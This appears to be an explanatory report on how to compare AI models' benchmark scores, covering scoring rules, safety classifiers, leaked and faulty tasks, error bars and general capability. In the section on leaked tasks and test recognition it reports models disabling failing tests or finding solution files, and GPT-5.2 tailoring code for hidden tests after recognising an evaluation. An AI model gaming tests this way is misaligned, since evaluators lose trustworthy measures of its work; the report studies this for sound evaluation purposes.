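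The number of attempts may be mentioned only briefly. The software developer Simon Willison notes that Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). If the attempts were independent, its average success rate on a single attempt could be as low as 70% (1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 99.2%). A rival that scored 85% on one attempt might therefore be better or worse than Astra.

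Scoring rules can differ even when the tasks are the same. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 46% on ARC-AGI-2 in spring 2026, and ARC Prize gave an August version of the model 61.3%. CAISI averages the scores of individual tasks, which isn't the official scoring method, so the update and the scoring rule could each account for part of the 15-point difference.

Human scores should also be measured the same way as the model scores they are compared with. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people can solve all of the benchmark's games. But the benchmark scores players on how few moves they need, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would get 48% on the public games. A table that lists 62.7% for Astra and 100% for humans compares Astra's efficiency with people's ability to solve the games at all.

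### Safeguards

Some safeguards are trained into the model, so that it refuses certain requests. Others are separate programs, often called classifiers, that scan the conversation and block dangerous material. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models, it had the separate safeguards on the American models switched off but left every model's refusal training in place.

A safeguard mismatch tends to cause failures concentrated in hacking and biology. Transcripts can confirm it because they show whether a model refused a task or tried and failed. CAISI measured refusals and safeguard interventions on ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. With the safeguards on, it counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before the model refused or its safeguards stopped it, and found that GLM-5.2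 never refused.

Safeguards can change an overall ranking. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) present a benchmark from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries. The best model scores only 12% on its tasks, which span 11 domains, including chip design, law and materials science. They call Claude Opus 5.5 the best all-round model, but say that safety classifiers lowered the overall scores of both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They therefore also published results without cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the three domains where classifiers sometimes intervene.

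For example, suppose all 11 domains count equally. Model A scores 15% in eight of them, but its classifiers block every task in the other three. Model B has no classifiers and scores 12% in every domain. Model B leads 12% to 10.9% overall, but model A leads 15% to 12% if the three blocked domains are excluded.

The result with classifiers on is the useful one for somebody choosing a product. Kan and colleagues name Muse Wonder Full as the best cyber model available, and they think Gemini 4 Carbon leads in biology probably because its classifiers are weaker. Neither result shows that the models themselves are more capable than Astra at hacking or biology. Dropping the three domains doesn't settle this either, because it removes the evidence instead of correcting it. The only way to find out is to test the models with the classifiers off, which usually requires the developer's help.

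SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in GDPx. It sells research subscriptions, and part of the article introducing the benchmark is only for paying readers. It built the benchmark with 14 data companies, and companies that sell AI training tasks benefit when the best models fail at valuable work on a prominent test. SemiAnalysis chose the domains where it expects AI to earn the most money, so its ranking may be more useful to investors than to readers who want a broad picture of what the models can do.

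### Running a matched comparison

A tester should start by reproducing at least one score that someone else has published. If the result is far off, something is probably wrong with the setup, and it's better to find out before testing the second model. The benchmark has to use the parts of the setup that matter for the comparison. CAISI matched DeepSeek's score for V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond almost exactly, but its score on SWE-bench Verified was more than six points below DeepSeek's. GPQA-Diamond involves no tools, so reproducing a score on it doesn't test the agent harness or its budget. A tester comparing agents should also reproduce a score from an agent benchmark.

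If the reproduction fails, a tester can look for the cause in the records of the test setups. CAISI's July 2026 report gives GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, while another report from that month gives it 24.4%. The standard error of the first score is 0.9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. CAISI used its own version of the benchmark, limited each task to 300 messages and switched on a setting called AutoNudge. A change to any of these could plausibly move the score by three points. To find the cause, a tester would have to compare the two setups line by line and rerun the model, changing one setting at a time.

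Next, the tester should fix the budget, in tokens or dollars, before seeing any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to raise it for a model that does poorly. They should also save a dated copy of any published score they compare against, because launch pages change. TNW reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, whereas the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9%. Those are ARC Prize's scores for "max" and "high" effort respectively, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the setting with the better result.

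Each model should then run in two configurations. The common configuration uses the same harness, tools and budget for every model. The best-effort configuration keeps the same budget but uses the general settings each developer recommends. If the same model wins in both, the result doesn't depend on which configuration is fairer. If the winner changes, the tester should report both results and label each with its configuration.

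Astra passes this test against GPT-5.6 Sol. It leads by 55 points on the standard harness and by about 60 with OpenAI's own settings. The second comparison is inexact because OpenAI tested Sol on the public games, while ARC Prize tested Astra on a semi-private set. But when ARC Prize verifies outside entries, it accepts differences of up to 15 points between the two sets, far less than Astra's lead.

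OpenAI's claim that Sol beats Claude Opus 5 is much weaker. It compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's settings to Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private games with the official harness. No one can adjust for the different games with much confidence. ARC Prize says the public games are harder, but in the official harness Sol scored 13.3% on them and only 7.8% on the semi-private games. When both models play the semi-private games in the official harness, Opus 5 leads by 22 points.

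## Telling a real difference from leaked items, faulty tests and chance

Even when two models are tested under identical conditions, the weaker one can score higher. It may have been trained on the answers, the tests may reject correct work, or it may have done well by chance.

### Leaked tasks

Contamination is hard to avoid on SWE-bench Verified because many developers train their models on the code and release notes of the projects its problems come from. The training data can therefore include the published bug fixes that serve as the benchmark's answer key.

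Leaked tasks distort a comparison only if they help one model more than the other. A tester therefore needs to know how much each model gained from them, which is much harder to find out than whether the tasks leaked.

One check for leaked items is to see whether a model can recite the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem. GPT-5 had the solution and used up to 15 turns to try to draw details from the other model. A judge model rated how much the other model revealed, and in the worst cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer itself. All three models could reproduce the fix or the exact wording for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID, produced the corrected code and its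 line numbers.

OpenAI's examples prove that the models had seen some of the problems, but they don't show how many points the models gained. OpenAI doesn't give a count of leaked problems for each model, so nobody can subtract the leak's effect from the scores. A model may also have learned from a fix that it can't recite, much as a student can benefit from a past paper without remembering its wording.

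Success on tasks that should be nearly impossible is another warning sign. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such problems. One came from the Django project, and its tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem description didn't specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. If all 31 solutions came from memory, they added six percentage points to its score on the 500 problems.

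Testers can also write new questions after a model's training has ended, as researchers did for GSM8K. Suppose model A scores 90% on the old questions and 78% on the new ones, while model B scores 84% and 80%. B's four-point drop may only mean that the new questions are harder. A's score fell eight points more than B's, which suggests that A's training data contained more of the old questions. With only 200 questions in each set, though, chance could plausibly produce that eight-point difference. Once someone publishes the new questions, they can leak into the training data of later models too.

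Rewording old questions takes less work than writing new ones. If a tester changes the names and numbers in a word problem, a model that memorised the answer will get the new version wrong. But a model that memorised the method will still get it right, so a steady score doesn't rule out a leak. A clumsy rewording can also make the question harder for a model that never saw the original.

Held-out benchmarks give better protection against leaked items. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 16 points on the private PortBench but by only five on the public SWE-bench Verified. The gap would narrow in this way if V4 Pro had seen more of the public problems. However, PortBench tests rewriting a program in another language, which is a different skill from the bug fixing in SWE-bench Verified. V4 Pro also trailed by 14 points on a public set of hacking challenges, so it may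 just be weaker at the kinds of work that PortBench and those challenges test.

Private tasks can leak too, because an evaluator testing a closed model has to send it the questions, usually through the developer's servers. CAISI notes that some third parties may have seen the "semi-private" tasks of ARC-AGI-2. In July 2026 NIST announced a testing programme that keeps its datasets out of developers' reach. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, researchers can contribute datasets and receive a comparison of leading models, while developers can submit models for testing.

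None of this helps if the model finds the answers during the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that models may look up benchmark answers online, find solution files left in the test environment or disable the tests they are failing. It recommends cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it and scanning transcripts for cheating.

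### Faulty tasks and the highest honest score

If some tasks reject correct solutions, a model can't legitimately score 100%. Subtracting the share of these tasks from 100% gives a rough ceiling for legitimate scores. The ceiling depends on what the auditors counted as a fault.

For its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They judged 59.4% of the problems so flawed that even the best model or human would find them extremely difficult or impossible:

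- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, while its tests cover two others as well.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

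Faulty problems made up 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or 16.4% of the full benchmark of 500. A model that solved all the problems except those 82 would score 83.6%.

CAISI measured 87.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 89.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI uses only 489 of the problems, but even if all 11 missing ones were among those that OpenAI's reviewers considered faulty, a model that failed the remaining faulty ones could score at most 85.5%. Opus 4.8 must therefore have passed at least eight of the problems the reviewers considered faulty, and Mythos Preview at least 20.

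Memorization is a likely explanation for a score above the ceiling, since the problems leaked. But a model might also guess the function name that the tests require from the project's conventions. Some of the faulty problems may also be easier than the reviewers thought, because a problem could end up in the audit even if o3 solved it in many of its 64 runs. Such a score is therefore a good reason to read the model's solutions to the faulty problems, but it doesn't prove that the model memorized them.

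A score below the ceiling doesn't rule out leaked items either. When OpenAI published its audit, the best score on the benchmark was 80.9%, but GPT-5.2 had already solved the benchmark's 31 nearly impossible problems.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

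Some of the broken tasks raise scores instead of limiting them, because their tests are too lenient and let incomplete solutions pass. Lenient tests were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. Without those tasks, the ceiling on scores is about 77% by the agents' count and 75% by the engineers', rather than the 70% that the full set of broken tasks would suggest. The best model scores 80.3%, which is three to five points above the ceiling.

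Memorization is a weaker explanation here, because OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-bench Pro and no model could recite a complete fix. Models may be able to pass some of the broken tasks by guessing well.

OpenAI also has an interest in which coding benchmarks people use, because it sells models that compete on them. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI's score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is six points below that of Claude Opus 4.8. Others can easily check the faulty problems OpenAI describes, though, because the problems and their tests are public.

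FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, had even more faults. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged "fatal errors" in about a third of the problems. The figure rose to 42% after human reviewers finished checking. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338 of the original 350.

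If each of those errors made the expected answer wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored at most 58% on the original version. The ceiling may have been higher, because a model can sometimes work out what a badly worded problem was meant to ask. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scored higher on the corrected version, with Claude Fable 5 reaching 87% on the three easier tiers. Comparing one model's score on the original version with another's on the corrected version would therefore greatly favour the second model.

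| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | Share of the benchmark they found faulty | Highest honest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | The 138 problems (of 500) that o3 did not solve consistently | at least 16.4% | about 84% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 suspicious tasks out of 731 | 27.4% or 34.1%, including lenient tests | about 75–77% |
| FrontierMath, original version | All 350 problems | 42% | about 58% |

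Faulty tasks also make models look closer in ability than they are. Suppose model A solves 90% of the sound tasks and model B solves 80%. If 42% of the benchmark's tasks are faulty and both models fail all of them, the models score 52% and 46%, so a ten-point lead shrinks to six. The order stays the same, which fits Epoch's finding that the rankings were similar after the corrections.

### Models that recognise a test

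While adding "edit_only" to the Django code, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." It had recognised it was being tested and wrote its code for the grader. It might not have added an unrequested feature for a real user.

One transcript can't show how often a model recognises that it is being tested. Testers can count the cases where a model mentions a test in its reasoning, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The Network adds that researchers are still working out how to measure this. If one model recognises tests more often than another and tries harder when it does, its lead may disappear in ordinary use.

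### The size of chance

A model that correctly answers 80% of all questions of some kind won't score exactly 80% on every set of them. The standard error measures how far its score typically is from 80%. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the share of tasks it passes and n is the number of tasks.

A score of 80% has a standard error of 7.3 percentage points on a benchmark with 30 tasks and 1.8 points on one with 489. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from 66% to 94% with 30 tasks and from 76% to 84% with 489.

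The standard error of the difference between two scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is larger than the standard error of either score because both scores contain error. Two models that score around 80% on the same 30 tasks have to be 20 points apart before the difference is clearly more than chance. With 489 tasks, a five-point difference is enough.

The formula can also reveal undisclosed details of a test. CAISI gives GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Verified score as 81.0 ± 1.8, which matches the error the formula predicts for 489 tasks. It gives DeepSeek V4 Pro's score as 73.6 ± 2.8, but the formula predicts an error of 2.0 for the same number of tasks. An error of 2.8 would correspond to about 250 tasks, so CAISI may have run V4 Pro on only about half of the benchmark.

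On PortBench, V4 Pro scores 43.8 ± 5.4 and GLM-5.2 scores 41.7 ± 4.5. PortBench gives partial credit, so its standard errors come from the spread of the task scores instead of from p(1−p), but they combine in the same way. The difference is 2.1 points, with a standard error of √(5.4² + 4.5²), or about 7.0. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about three times in four. The 95% interval for V4 Pro's lead runs from −12 to +16 points, so the test doesn't show which model is better.

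It's important to check what a "±" stands for. In CAISI's tables of benchmark scores it's one standard error, but in its estimates of overall capability it's a 95% interval, which is about twice as wide.

### Comparing models task by task

The calculation above treats the two scores as if they came from different tests. When the models take the same test, some of the luck cancels out, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores. Testers can take advantage of this by comparing the models task by task (a paired comparison).

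Suppose models A and B attempt the same 100 tasks. Both pass 70 and both fail 18. A alone passes another ten and B alone passes two, so A scores 80% and B scores 72%. If the scores are treated as coming from separate tests, A's eight-point lead has a standard error of 6.0 points and could easily be chance. Comparing the models task by task reduces the standard error to 3.4 points. The 88 tasks with the same result for both models don't help to show which is better, and A passed ten of the other 12. If the models were equally good, a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, would happen only about 4% of the time.

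Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates the standard error of a paired difference from only the two models' standard errors and the correlation r between their scores on individual tasks: √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂). CAISI doesn't report this correlation for PortBench. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the error of the difference between V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 from 7.0 to 5.0 points. Even a correlation of 0.8 would leave an error of 3.2 points, which is larger than the difference itself, so a paired comparison would be unlikely to show which model is better.

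Readers who have only the published totals can use the standard error of one model's score to estimate the paired error of the difference between two models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the two errors are usually about the same. For two models scoring about 80% on 489 tasks, this gives an error of about 1.8 points, instead of 2.6 if the scores are treated as independent, so a difference of about 3.5 points is enough to be statistically significant.

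### Repeated runs and related tasks

Most models can give different answers to the same question, so the error in a score comes partly from this variation and partly from the choice of questions. Running each question several times and averaging reduces only the error from varying answers. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, running each question four times instead of once halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

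Wang found that, for pairs of leading models, variation between runs usually adds more error than the choice of questions, so repeated runs are often worthwhile. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems need to be 11 points apart for a clear result without pairing or repeated runs. Pairing their results question by question cuts this to eight points, and adding repeated runs cuts it to between two and four.

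Ten answers to the same question don't count as ten separate questions, though, so a tester who runs 198 questions ten times and enters n = 1,980 into the formula will underestimate the error. The correct method is to average the ten results for each question and then use n = 198.

Related questions cause a similar mistake. MGSM, a multilingual mathematics benchmark, consists of 250 problems translated into different languages, for 2,500 questions in total. A model that can't solve a problem in English will probably fail it in French too. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The standard error tripled on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from just 12 projects, so its true standard error may also be larger than the formula gives. Wang's shortcut doesn't correct for related questions.

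A tester can work out beforehand how many questions a comparison needs. Miller calculates that it takes 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, if results don't vary between runs and the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. That figure seems to contain an arithmetic error, because those assumptions give about 730. Both numbers are larger than the number of questions in SWE-bench Verified, and several times larger than GPQA-Diamond's 198.

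### Which questions the error bar covers

An error bar can show the uncertainty in a model's accuracy on either the questions in a benchmark or all similar questions. NIST calls these "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" in its statistical guidance of February 2026, which NIST's *New Report* summarises. For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty comes from the model's answers varying from run to run. Generalized accuracy has a wider error bar because a different set of questions might have suited the model better or worse.

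NIST tested its methods on 22 models and three benchmarks. It points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, the higher-scoring model is better on the benchmark's questions, but the result doesn't show that it's better at that kind of question in general. Claims about a model's capability nearly always require generalized accuracy.

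NIST also recommends a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. It often gives narrower error bars but relies on more assumptions about the data, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose.

### Ranges of rank

A leaderboard gives every model a single rank, even when the order of some models is due to chance. Giving each model a range of ranks is more accurate. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are clearly better than it, and its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse. The table shows these ranges for the PortBench scores in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, calculated with the unpaired formula.

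| Model | PortBench score | Range of rank, testing each pair at 5% | Range of rank, allowing for ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 3 | 3–4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 4–5 | 3–5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 4–5 | 4–5 |

The last column uses a stricter threshold of 0.5% for each pair because five models make ten pairs, and each pair is another chance for luck to look like a real difference. A leaderboard of 20 equally good models has 190 pairs, and nine or ten of them would appear to differ at the usual 5% threshold. Opus 4.8's 17-point lead over V4 Pro just misses the 0.5% threshold, although a paired comparison might well confirm it.

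Some leaderboards print an error bar next to each model. Wang shows that one bar per model can't be right for every comparison. Two similar models tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so the error in the difference between their scores is smaller than it would be for two dissimilar models. If leaderboards published each model's result on every task, readers could calculate the right error for any two models.

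## Whether one benchmark can stand for overall capability

Models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on the others, so a lead on one benchmark that has survived all these checks is evidence that the model is more capable overall. Running one benchmark also costs much less than running nine.

### Scores on different benchmarks rise together

A rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks order the same models. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations for every pair among 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was only slightly higher for benchmarks from the same category, such as mathematics or coding (0.79), than for benchmarks from different categories (0.68). Epoch's notes on its method swap these two figures, presumably by mistake.

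Two benchmarks with a correlation of about 0.7 can still disagree about which model is best. If five models finish in the order A, B, C, D, E on one benchmark and B, C, A, D, E on another, the rank correlation is 0.7, but the top model on the first benchmark is third on the second. Some of Epoch's correlations may rest on as few as five models. With so few, two unrelated benchmarks would reach 0.7 or more by chance about 12% of the time.

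Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Greg Burnham, studies all the benchmarks together using principal component analysis, which can summarize a table of scores with a few weighted sums called components. The first component captures as much as possible of the variance, a measure of how much the models' scores differ. The second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The first component would capture 100% of the variance if all the benchmarks separated the models in the same way, whereas every component would capture a similar small share if the benchmarks were unrelated.

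Burnham found that the first component explains about half the variance. Its main weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA-Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so a model scores high on it by doing well across the benchmarks. He calls this component general capability.

Correlations and principal components describe the same pattern, so they aren't two separate pieces of evidence. If K benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component accounts for (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variance. For 12 benchmarks with a correlation of 0.79, that is 81%. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found a figure close to this, 79%, for 12 benchmarks on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Their average rank correlation was 0.79 across 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting).

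By the same formula, Burnham's figure of one half corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.5. This may be because he included more unusual benchmarks, such as video questions and a factory-building game. But he had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which could make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

Earlier researchers found the same pattern using factor analysis, a related method that separates what the benchmarks share from what is unique to each. Kearns describes two of these studies. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found an average correlation of 0.56 between benchmarks across 29 models and identified three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found an average correlation of 0.73, a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance, and a smaller factor for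 reading, writing and specialist knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models on ten benchmarks.

If scores rise together, a few of them should be enough to predict the rest. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collects 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. It treats 27 of the models as if each had just been released, and predicts each one's scores using only older models and a few of its own results. The typical error was about nine points with one known score and about five points with five known scores. The second figure slightly understates the error because the five known scores count as predictions with no error.

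Scores on some agent benchmarks can also roughly predict scores on others. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) predicted half the scores on 54 agent benchmark metrics from the other half, with a typical error of about six points. The predictions were based on only 16 combinations of model and harness.

An error of nine points still lets a reader distinguish a leading model from a mediocre one, but competing frontier models are often less than nine points apart.

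### Comparing old models with new ones

Much of the correlation between benchmarks comes from comparing models of very different ages. Epoch AI's data includes METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete, for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. GPT-2 XL would score below Opus 4.5 on almost any benchmark, and each such pair raises the correlation. Epoch AI warns about this and contrasts METR's data with Fiction.liveBench, which covers only models released since December 2024. The order of models so close in age is more likely to differ between benchmarks.

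Statisticians call this problem range restriction. Suppose that scores on benchmarks X and Y have a correlation of r across all models. If both sets of scores have a variance of 1, then Y equals rX plus some scatter with a variance of 1 − r². Now keep only a group of models whose spread on X (the standard deviation) is a fraction u of the original. The scatter in Y stays as large as before, but the part of Y that follows X shrinks. The correlation within the group is

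r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the correlation is 0.9 in the full group and a subgroup's spread is 30% as wide, the numerator is 0.27 and the denominator is √(0.19 + 0.073), or 0.513. The correlation within the subgroup is therefore only 0.53.

| Correlation across all models | Within a group half as spread out (u = 0.5) | Within a group 30% as spread out (u = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
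| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

The strength of the correlation makes a big difference to someone picking the better of two models. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the probability that two randomly chosen models rank in the same order on both benchmarks is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. That is 86% for a correlation of 0.9 but only 68% for a correlation of 0.53, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

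The formula applies to Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves instead of their order, so it doesn't work for Epoch's median of 0.73. It also assumes a straight-line relationship, equal scatter at every level, and a group selected by its scores on X. Real benchmark scores bunch near 0% and 100%, so the table gives only a rough idea of how far the correlation falls. But competing frontier models are this kind of narrow group, and they are the models people most want to compare.

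Another way to test the effect of age is to predict each model's score from its release date, then correlate only the deviations from those predictions. Krakauer (2026) did this in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* for 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. When Zhu made a similar adjustment, the main factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop is −5 to 33 percentage points, so Zhu's data are consistent with no drop. Zhu also reports that Kearns adjusted for model size instead of age in a set of open models, which lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

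Much of the agreement among benchmarks remains after each adjustment, so age and size don't explain all of it. However, adjusting for release date still leaves models of very different capability in the sample. A company may release a flagship model and a small, cheap one in the same month, and most benchmarks will rank the flagship higher.

Krakauer also found that the first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among seven from the following six months. He thinks scores on different benchmarks became less correlated because developers had begun to specialise. That's plausible, but seven models per period are too few to be confident about it.

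Scores on two benchmarks can be positively correlated across a wide range of models but negatively correlated among similar ones. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) studied a leaderboard of 4,576 open models. Across all of them, scores on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, had a correlation of about +0.5 with scores on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. In a selected group of 188 models, the correlation was −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to size, because larger models tend to do better on both benchmarks. In the smaller group, no weighted average of the two scores could have a correlation above 0.42 with both. The negative correlation is specific to those 188 models, but relying on one benchmark can also mislead on the full leaderboard, where the model with the best average across six benchmarks ranked 441st on MATH.

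### What general capability leaves out

The second component in Burnham's analysis is only slightly larger than random data would produce. It gives positive weights to agent benchmarks, including 0.42 for The Agent Company and 0.35 for OSWorld, and negative weights to benchmarks of video, vision and very hard mathematics. Burnham first described it as being good at agent tasks but bad at vision and mathematics, until a colleague told him that it simply described Claude. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so he named the component "Claudiness".

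Zeng and Papailiopoulos found something similar in their larger collection of scores. Four of the five models with the highest values on their second factor are Claude models, and competition mathematics is at the opposite end. But benchmarks in which agents search the web are also at the mathematics end, so the two analyses don't agree about agent tasks in general.

The choice of benchmark matters most when two models have about the same general capability. If a Claude model and an OpenAI model from the period Burnham studied were equally capable overall, testing them only on OSWorld would favour the Claude model, and testing them only on FrontierMath would favour the OpenAI model.

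Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested six possible structures on individual answers from more than 4,000 models on the same open leaderboard. They preferred one in which each answer depends on a general factor and a separate factor for that benchmark. They then used it to predict answers they had held back. Given one correct and one wrong answer, it assigned the correct one a higher chance of being correct 95% of the time. With a general factor alone, the figure was 90%. Six unrelated factors, one for each benchmark, also reached 95% but were worse at explaining why scores on different benchmarks rise together.

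They then ranked the models by the general factor alone, after adjusting for influences such as who had submitted each model. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The leaderboard average was therefore a good way to find strong models but a poor way to identify the very best ones. Range restriction is probably part of the reason, since the top models already had similar scores.

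It isn't clear how far these results carry over to frontier models. Many models on the open leaderboard are modified or merged versions of a few base models, so 4,000 models provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 separately trained models would. Frontier models come from a handful of companies that each use their own data and training methods.

Zhu's sample is closer to the models people usually compare. It includes four benchmarks of professional or agent work, and Zhu tried to predict the models' scores on each from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. A single number therefore captured most of the differences between the models, but it was an average of 11 benchmarks, not a score on one. The models also still differed in age, and release timing and scale alone explained 46% of the variance.

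### One ability or many

Burnham suggests two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, and when they do, the model gets better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to improve each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities at once.

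The two worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. Burnham thinks Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics. He sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, which they would have less reason to buy if one ability determined performance on every task. But he notes that this training might also improve performance on other tasks.

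The open leaderboard provides evidence for both explanations. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rises steadily with model size, as expected if a single change could improve everything. However, some models follow instructions better or worse than their general capability would predict, and this difference depends almost entirely on how developers tuned them, not on their size.

Psychologists have had a similar argument since 1904 about whether one score can stand for a person's overall mental ability. That year, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer explains that a general factor can usefully summarize test results without causing them.

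*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* points out that factor analysis can also miss an ability completely, because it works from differences between models. If every model of a generation has an ability, or none does, that ability won't show up as a factor. The paper adds that different studies have found one, two or three factors, depending on the models and benchmarks they used. Its own method defines 18 capabilities in advance and rates how much of each a task requires. The objection to factor analysis helps promote that method, but it holds whether or not those 18 capabilities are the right ones.

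For someone relying on one benchmark, the difference between the two worlds matters most when a developer trains specifically for that benchmark. In the deep world, this training either improves the model at everything or does very little, unless the answers have leaked. In the contingent world, it can raise the score on that benchmark and leave scores on other benchmarks unchanged. The more people treat a benchmark as a measure of overall capability, the more reason developers have to train for it.

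To test which scenario is true, Burnham proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark of an unusual task and checking whether its scores follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for it.

### When one benchmark is enough

A single benchmark can support an overall ranking if the models are far apart in capability. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used predicted scores to order pairs of models on a benchmark, and the order was right for 84% of all pairs and 92% of pairs at least five points apart. Their predictions used about half of each model's scores, so a ranking based on a single benchmark is likely to be less accurate. Comparing models that are closer in capability takes more benchmarks. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, but not across its full suite.

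The benchmark also has to agree with others when the models are of similar strength. A tester can check this by taking models released within a few months of each other, leaving out the small ones, and correlating their scores on the benchmark with their average scores on the other benchmarks. That average should exclude the benchmark being checked. Epoch AI's overall index, the ECI, has a median correlation of 0.90 with individual benchmarks, but Epoch notes that high correlations are expected because the index uses those same benchmarks as input.

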